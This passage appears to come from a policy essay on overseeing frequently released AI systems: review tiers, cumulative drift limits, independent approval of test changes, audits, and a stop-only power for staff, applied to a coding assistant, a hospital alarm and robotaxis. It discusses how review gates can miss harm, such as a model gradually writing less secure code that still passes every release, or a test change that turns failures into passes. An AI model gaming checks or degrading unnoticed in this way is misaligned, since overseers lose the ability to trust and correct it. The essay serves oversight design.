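The preset limits should measure change from the last version that a person reviewed, so that small changes add up. If the share of requests that Composer answers with a question instead of an edit rises by 0.1 percentage points with each release, a limit of two points will trigger human review after twenty releases, or about four days.

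A change to a test needs an independent approver because it can turn a failure into a pass without improving the product. One precaution is to run the old and new tests side by side for a while. Favarò and colleagues report that Waymo does something similar, often treating new or revised criteria as background information at first and counting them towards approval only later.

The periodic review guards against bio-creep, which the automatic tier could otherwise allow. Feng, Emerson and Simon note that a maker might defend comparing every update only with the original, because the law requires only that a device do better than care without it. That would allow the product to lose all its gains since the original, so the board should compare the current version with both the original and the best version since.

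For a product like Composer, people might make 24 decisions a year about rewards, data rules and tests, make two about the envelope, and carry out four periodic reviews. At 16 hours each, these 30 tasks would take 480 hours a year, only slightly more than spending 15 minutes glancing at every release.

Engineers in a hurry will want to call every change routine, so the person who proposes a change shouldn't also choose its tier. Occasional audits would help catch changes placed in the wrong tier. If 35 of a year's 1,750 releases (one in fifty) are in the wrong tier, an inspector who closely examines a random 5% of all releases has about an 83% chance of seeing at least one of them, but would still have to recognize the mistake.

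A company could test the arrangement by secretly planting faulty candidates, much as the researchers did with the dangerous command, and counting how many each gate stops. The planted candidates must never reach users. The company could then compare the faults caught per hour of review with the rate when a person signs every release. A serious weakness of this test is that it covers only faults somebody thought to plant.

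### Power to stop without power to release

Operators and field staff should be able to stop a system or refuse an update, but not to release a new version or put a stopped system back into use. A nurse who sees an alarm miss three patients in one night has very good grounds for saying that something is wrong with it, but can't tell whether a retrained version is better.

The two powers need different amounts of evidence. If $p$ is the chance that a suspected fault is real, $H$ the harm it would do and $C$ the cost of an unnecessary stop, then stopping makes sense when

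$$pH > C.$$

If the fault would do fifty times as much harm as a needless stop, staff should stop the system whenever they think the chance of a real fault is above 2%. Many of these stops will turn out to be unnecessary, and if the company punishes staff for them, staff will soon not stop the system at all. Before the system restarts, someone has to show that the fault is gone or that a restriction keeps the system away from it. That takes the kind of evidence a release needs, and the person on duty is badly placed to judge it with customers waiting.

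CrowdStrike's customers now have this kind of power. They can take pattern files early, wait, or refuse them, and Meyers told Congress that the company can't override their choice. No customer can send a file to anyone else. Until a computer gets a new file, it lacks the latest protection against attacks.

Stopping can also be dangerous, as when robotaxis blocked traffic during San Francisco's blackout, so the company has to decide in advance what "stop" means. For a robotaxi, it might mean finishing the trip safely and taking no more passengers. A hospital could return to the previous alarm and have nurses check patients more often until someone finds the fault.

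Under a stop-only rule, Waymo's remote assistant in Michigan could have halted a moving car but couldn't have sent a stopped one past a school bus's extended stop arm. The drawback is that a car would have to wait until the bus left or an employee arrived if it mistook a parked bus for a loading one.

### A coding assistant

Composer suits the automatic tier better than the other products here because most of its errors are easy to correct and it has enough users to measure small changes. Cursor could keep releasing a version every five hours as long as the reward, data rules and tests stay the same. If its engineers wanted to change how invalid tool calls count, a named colleague outside the team would have to approve the change. Letting the model work unattended for hours, or change a customer's live systems, would expand what the model is allowed to do and would need a board's approval.

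Customers could refuse a new version or go back to an earlier one. This would give a company with a delicate project some protection, but it would also split users among several versions and leave Cursor with less data on each.

The arrangement would miss harm that neither users nor tests detect. If Composer gradually wrote less secure code that still ran well, users would keep its edits, the reward would rise and every release would pass, so nobody would have a reason to stop it. The periodic review might find the decline, but only if the board hired someone to attack the code. The arrangement might not have stopped the GPT-4o update either. The new reward based on users' ratings would have gone to a named person for approval, but that person might have seen the same encouraging results and approved it.

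### A hospital alarm

A maker that retrains a hospital alarm twice a year doesn't need an automatic tier. Someone can spend a week reviewing each version, since two weeks of work a year is reasonable for software that monitors patients in intensive care. In the United States, a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) could already let the maker release a planned update without a new submission. The proposal would add an approver outside the development team and a regular comparison with the best earlier version. The maker would still have to submit any new claim to the FDA.

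Automatic limits would be risky here even if updates were frequent, because successful treatment distorts the hospital's records. The test cases should come from outside that feedback loop, such as episodes that doctors have reviewed without relying on what happened after treatment. Assembling these cases is expensive, and doctors will disagree about some of them.

The power to stop a new version works well if the alarm goes off constantly, because everybody on the ward notices. It works less well if the alarm goes quiet, because nurses may welcome the quiet and not realize that the new version is missing patients. The maker would therefore have to combine reports from many hospitals and have the power to stop the version in all of them.

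### A robotaxi

Almost no changes to the driving software should be released without human approval. The worst failures are too rare to measure before release, and a faulty version can hurt people who never agreed to use it. Waymo's Safety Board already has the final say on releases and should keep it. Changes that only limit where or when the cars drive, such as keeping them away from a flooded road, should need no approval, provided that the cars can stop or turn back safely.

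The proposal would mainly change who decides when a system returns to service after a serious failure. In the summer of 2026, Waymo decided for itself when its cars were ready to return to freeways. With the change, a regulator would have to agree, and would need to see the number of incursions per construction zone the cars passed.

After repeated violations, a school district could have the power to make robotaxis avoid stopped school buses for two weeks. A regulator would then have to extend the order or let it lapse. The time limit matters because some local officials would like to keep robotaxis out altogether, whatever the evidence. Current Texas law doesn't allow a district to have this power.

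This arrangement would not have reliably prevented the faulty August 2025 release, because the approvers might still have lacked the right test. It could have shortened how long the cars kept passing buses, but only because Austin's district had cameras that showed a pattern.
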